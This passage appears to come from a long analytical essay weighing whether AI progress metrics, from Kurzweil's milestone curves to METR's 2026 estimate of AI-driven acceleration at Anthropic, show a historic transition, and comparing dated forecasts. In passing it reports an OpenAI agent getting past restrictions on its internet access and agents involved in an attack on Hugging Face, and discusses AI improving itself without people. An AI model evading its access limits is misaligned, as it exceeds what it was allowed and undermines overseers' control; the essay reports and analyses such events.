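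The blogger Kevin Drum made a related complaint in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). He noted that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the present, and that extending the line to the previous month implied major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend such a plot, and that it shows only that change accelerated in the past. This reply deals with Drum's extrapolation, but it also means the chart can't support a forecast. The objection about selection remains, because it applies to the past as well.

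Other people have found the same pattern, which is one possible defence. According to *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list independently of Kurzweil, and it closely fits a curve that reaches infinity around 2027. Independent lists rule out the suspicion that Kurzweil rigged his, but not a bias that everyone shares, such as knowing more about the recent past. The same article points out that a similar curve fit world population when Heinz von Foerster published it in 1960. Population growth has since slowed, so a good fit to the past did not mean that the curve would continue.

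People do not always favour recent events, as the Newseum's ranking of the century's news shows. The bias towards recent events is probably stronger in lists that cover billions of years, because compilers know far more about the last few centuries than about everything before them.

Modis fitted two curves to his milestones. If change grew exponentially, the next milestones were due in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and by 2022 they would be arriving every six days. If it followed an S-curve, which speeds up and then slows down, the next was due in about 2033. In 2012, the year of the ImageNet result, he saw no obvious candidate for a new milestone and took that as evidence for the S-curve.

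In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis later reported that there were still no milestones where the exponential trend had predicted them, and suggested that the one due around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI and other fields. By 2025, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, he was counting AI as the latest milestone, about as important as the Internet. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he still expects a slowdown. An AI milestone in the 2030s would support his S-curve, while one in 2012 would fit neither the S-curve nor the exponential well. The result of testing his forecast therefore depends on which date historians choose for the milestone, and nobody had to choose that date in advance.

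### If another approach had succeeded

Language models are the most widely used AI systems today, and people rank earlier events largely by how they contributed to them. The ranking could change if AGI came from something else. The table imagines histories written after two other outcomes:

| Event | Likely standing now | If learning by trial and error led to AGI | If logic-based programs led to AGI |
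|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (1958) | Early ancestor | Early ancestor | Start of a long detour |
| Fifth Generation (1982) | Expensive failure | Expensive failure | Right idea on inadequate machines |
| Deep Blue (1997) | End of an older approach | Early success for search | Proof that hand-built knowledge could win |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Famous success beside the main line | Start of the main line | Success that owed much to search |
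| Transformer (2017) | Foundation of language models | Useful component | Most popular of the detours |

A mixture of these is more likely than any one alone, and it may already be changing the ranking of milestones. Since 2024, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to train language models to solve math and programming problems. A historian of those models now has more reason than one writing in 2022 to discuss AlphaGo and the reinforcement-learning papers that won prizes in 2026.

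The ImageNet result would keep a high place in most of these histories, because both language models and AlphaGo depend on large neural networks. It would lose that place only if AGI came from a method that didn't use them. The transformer's place is less secure, because another design might replace it, as it replaced LSTM. The 2017 paper would then become another important predecessor.

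## Whether present AI measurements show a transition under way

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and attributed the speedup largely to AI. Some readers took this as a sign that AI had begun to drive its own development. Others thought it showed only that models had become better at the kind of test METR and Anthropic can score.

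### What the capability tests measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, so that people can compare models tested on different ones. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

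A point on this scale has no obvious meaning, so forecasters often convert points into METR's time horizon. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 80% horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, and METR also estimates a 50% horizon. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every four months or a little longer. It grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours by early 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

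The same proportional increase on this scale can be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

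Both measures also rely heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on such tasks, so we would expect progress on them to be fastest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easily checked answers.

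METR has begun to test this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

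ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%. That September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own method of managing which information stays available to the model. Both scores show very fast progress, but only the lower score leaves a large gap between AI and people. The Foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI.

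### Use outside the laboratories

Adoption figures cover much more of the economy and have risen more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. A firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or has one employee who drafts letters with it, so this figure could badly understate or overstate the change.

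Productivity figures are closer to what matters, but they depend on what people count as output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Similarly, Narayanan wrote in September that many companies had roughly reached the stage where AI could write nearly all their code, and that they were shipping software moderately faster, with unclear benefits to users. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode at that stage.

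Slow productivity growth is weak evidence that no transition is under way. American factories had electric motors for more than thirty years before their productivity surged. Partway through that period, an observer would have seen the new technology in use but only modest gains, much as observers do today.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The fastest change may be inside the AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic scores its models on AECI, its own version of Epoch's index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast.

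METR's 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate itself ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. On the central figures, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

If the true ratio is 1.1, the same calculation gives less than 1.1, which would hardly be noticeable.

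METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not start growing faster. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be right, because training compute is only one input.

Naam also thinks that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the leading models. Epoch's figure for the whole industry has not doubled, which supports him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models Anthropic has not released, so Epoch's public index could not have shown it.

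Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If the full version, about 100 pages long, survives and someone releases it, historians will be able to judge the acceleration better than the public could in 2026.

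In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive.

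OpenAI publishes more detail about its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026 its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varied greatly by type of work:

| Work given to OpenAI's agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
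| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

These figures do not come from a fixed test. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress. Researchers may also learn which tasks to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate it. OpenAI's specialists also said that people still came up with most of the key ideas behind its latest models. One of them thought he was better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

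Naam uses the same data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Time horizons converted from index scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He is right that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job an AI can take over. But some users don't need 80% success. The same agents come close to 50% on tasks of two to four hours, which is very useful when a researcher can quickly discard the failures.

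Suppose that AI research slows down in 2027 and no transition follows. The figures would still be evidence of something:

| Measure | What it would show if no transition followed |
|---|---|
| Epoch's index | Models improved quickly on tests that resembled their training. |
| METR's time horizons | Models could finish long software tasks with clear goals, but not the jobs those tasks came from. |
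| ARC-AGI-3 | Solving unfamiliar puzzles mattered less to general ability than people had thought. |
| Adoption by firms | AI became ordinary office software. |
| AI's part in AI research | Researchers handed over much of their work, but progress depended on the part they kept. |

### A clear trend made of unclear events

A trend can be much easier to establish than the importance of any one model. Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper figure is about 13 times the lower one, a gap of about 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The measurement therefore can't show whether Opus 4.6 was a leap or a routine improvement. An error of that size matters far less for the trend, because the horizon has grown from seconds to hours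 over six years.

Changes in the trend are harder to see. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. METR later estimated that the acceleration at Anthropic began in October 2025, and published this estimate thirteen months after that date. Andrew Abbott's test for a turning point would require an even longer wait.

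The models behind the new trend are also largely unknown to the public. Three finished training between July and October 2026 under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An outsider listing the important events of 2026 that autumn could not have included them, much as newspaper editors voting on the top stories of 1942 could not have chosen the first nuclear chain reaction.

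Defining the transition in advance does not settle whether it has begun. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, recounts that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this definition. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, read the same policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which Cotra did not work on, agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

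### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect no visible milestone

In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI will be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects. They think people are looking for the wrong kind of event, one like the atomic bomb, which was unmistakable and immediately affected the war and then the balance of power.

They argue that AGI will not be visible because no particular level of ability matters more than the levels just below it. A system can greatly outperform people at some tasks and fail at others that seem trivial, so whether it looks like AGI depends on which tasks an observer has in mind. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement.

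They also think AGI won't have an immediate impact, because an ability changes the economy only as it spreads. Companies have to design products around it, train their workers and reorganise, and governments have to settle the legal questions. This took decades with electricity, computers and the internet. They don't expect one country to gain a lasting advantage by building AGI first, since knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly between countries. A country's gains depend more on how well its companies and government use AI.

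They apply similar reasoning to danger. They define capability as what a system can do and power as what people allow it to do to the world. They think people can keep increasing capability while limiting power, and that companies have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without oversight.

An AI system's effects therefore depend on decisions people make after its release, so its outcome is still unsettled in Danto's sense. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor would apply the label "AGI" only in retrospect. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable, so a large change over several decades would fit their view.

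July's attack on Hugging Face complicates the part about power because it shows that a company can misjudge how much power its agents have. It does not show that control is impossible, since OpenAI could still shut its agents down.

### The case for rapid change

People who expect rapid change mostly accept that hospitals and law firms will adopt AI slowly. They think the decisive change will happen inside a few AI companies, which can use AI to improve AI without waiting for new laws or retrained industries. Better models could speed up the research that produces the next models, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. By the time the rest of the economy had adapted to the AI of 2026, these companies might have something far more capable.

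METR's estimate fits this account but does not establish it. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old speed, and call the amount of progress that used to take a year an "old year". If the speed stays at double, the next two years bring four old years of progress. If the speed instead doubles again after every two old years of progress, the first two old years take one year, the next two take six months, and the next two take three months. The total stays below two years however many steps are added, so this model predicts unlimited progress within two years, though in reality something would have to stop the acceleration earlier. Progress is the same in both cases during the first year, so measurements from that year could not distinguish them.

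METR looked for limits that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months and found no significant ones in algorithms, computing power or data. METR was not confident in this finding because its view of the limits changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted that analysis too, according to Mowshowitz.

Narayanan thinks people will be one limit. His September post responded to a chart in which Anthropic rated how far AI had automated its research. The company said that Claude was leading 26% of the work by August, up from under 1% in February, and that none of the work had reached the top level of automation. Narayanan expects that AI will eventually do whatever people can specify as a task, leaving people with the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. He also argues that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole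 has slowed, so more productive researchers may not mean faster progress. He allows that this could change if AI builds its successor without people, and he and Kapoor have called for early warning systems to detect such a closed loop.

Both sides therefore agree on what to watch but disagree about whether the remaining human work is a small gap or a lasting limit. OpenAI's figures fit either view, because agents are poor at some parts of research but improved quickly between March and October.

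### Forecasts with dates

Written forecasts will let people check later what each side expected. The AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over its own development, has revised its forecasts several times. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. After METR's report came out, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030.

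Mowshowitz thinks this goes too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, gave a more immediate warning. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes it and describes it as an outlier. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow again because companies could not keep increasing the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning at the same rate.

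| Source of the forecast | Made in | Forecast | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | A "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government | May 2027 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | Time horizons will probably return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | End of 2027 |
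| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | A target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | March 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | It would be surprising to have nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, without a slowdown | End of 2028 |
| Narayanan | September 2026 | Even full automation of tasks in most cognitive jobs will not cause a discontinuity | No date |

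Some of these forecasts will be hard to score. AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, and no company is likely to face that choice. The forecasts for 2027 also assume no deliberate slowdown, so a long pause would leave them untested. Christiano gives no number for his "reasonable chance" of disaster, so a quiet six months would be compatible with his warning. Narayanan's forecast has no deadline, and he could accept that a great deal had changed without calling it a discontinuity.

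Forecasters who expect fast AI progress have recently underestimated it. Cotra published forecasts for 2026 in January, and a month later wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that those for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. But a forecaster who is right that progress will accelerate can still be wrong about what AI will be able to do. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could do at this point by more than a hundredfold.

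The size of the November revision is another reason for caution. If one heavily redacted report can move an expert's median by about three years, his evidence about the date was weak, even if the evidence that AI is improving is strong.

### Is this likely to be the most influential time?

The philosopher William MacAskill has given a general reason to doubt claims that one's own time is special. "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?" (2020) responds to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that we live during the hinge of history. In it, MacAskill asks when an extra unit of resources, spent directly on doing good, would achieve the most for the long-term future.

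MacAskill argues first from base rates. If civilisation could last for 100,000 centuries, and we start with no reason to favour any of them, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1 in 100,000. To raise that to 10%, we would need evidence about 11,000 times as likely if ours is the most influential century as if it is not. He did not think the evidence was nearly that strong. His second argument is that people's ability to shape the future has grown as they have learned more, so later generations will probably have more influence than we do.

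Toby Ord replied to an earlier version of MacAskill's paper that the starting probability should be higher for early times, because nobody later can have as much influence if people destroy themselves or permanently fix how the world is run. If this raises the starting probability to 1 in 100, evidence only 11 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false would be enough to reach 10%. In a published reply, Andreas Mogensen criticised both of MacAskill's arguments and argued that his definition of influence is ambiguous.

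Ord's objection seems right, because we know that we live early in any very long future. The starting probability that this is the decisive century then matters more than any of the AI measurements. A doubling in the growth rate of test scores is fairly likely if AI is important but gradual, so it can't be thousands of times as likely if this is the decisive century. It could still shift the opinion of someone who started at 1 in 100.

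MacAskill's argument also does not settle whether a transition is under way, because a great transition can happen at a time that is not the most influential of all, as the Industrial Revolution presumably did. In 2025, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

### Six events and three possible outcomes

The following exercise, which is not a forecast, illustrates how a historian might describe six events of 2025 and 2026 after each of three outcomes.

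OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and in September announced a wider pause after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers from 1859. He wrote that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

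| Event | If AGI came soon | If AI spread slowly | If progress stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of o3 (April 2025) | Early step towards AI that could act for itself | One of many improvements that made AI useful | Example of people calling a model AGI too soon |
| Hugging Face attack (July 2026) | Early failure to control AI agents | Accident that shaped security rules | Proof that even limited agents could do harm |
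| OpenAI's pauses (August–September 2026) | Delay that bought useful time, or too little | Forerunner of routine safety stoppages | Brief interruption before a longer one |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Main attempt to govern AI before it was too late | First draft of later regulation | Relic of a political scare |
| METR's report (November 2026) | First outside measurement of AI speeding up its own development | Sound measurement that people read too much into | High point of a false alarm |
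| Reported Riemann proof (November 2026) | Sign that AI could do original research | Landmark in mathematics | Landmark in mathematics, with few equals elsewhere |

If events are judged by their consequences, the attack and the proof have the strongest claims to importance across the three columns. The attack harmed another company and gave everyone who uses AI agents a reason to improve their security. The proof, if mathematicians accept it, settles a question they have worked on for more than 160 years. Both events matter whether or not AGI arrives, but their descriptions change from column to column, so a person in 2026 could correctly judge the attack important without knowing what larger development it began.

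The historical importance of the pauses and the accord depends most on the outcome. Historians have little reason to remember a voluntary agreement unless it leads to binding rules or keeps a dangerous system from being built. METR's report ranks higher by Counsell's criterion, which judges an event by what it reveals. After any of the three outcomes, the report would show what informed people believed in 2026 and how little of the evidence the public could see.

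This method favours events that were already famous when someone drew up the list. All six received attention within days, as Deep Blue did in 1997. The method can't include an equivalent of the LSTM paper, or events that are still unfolding. In early December, three American government bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in codebreaking, and eight large companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz put off writing about it until the situation was clearer. He wrote that some of the things AI would turn out to be able to break "will seem obvious in hindsight" and others won't.
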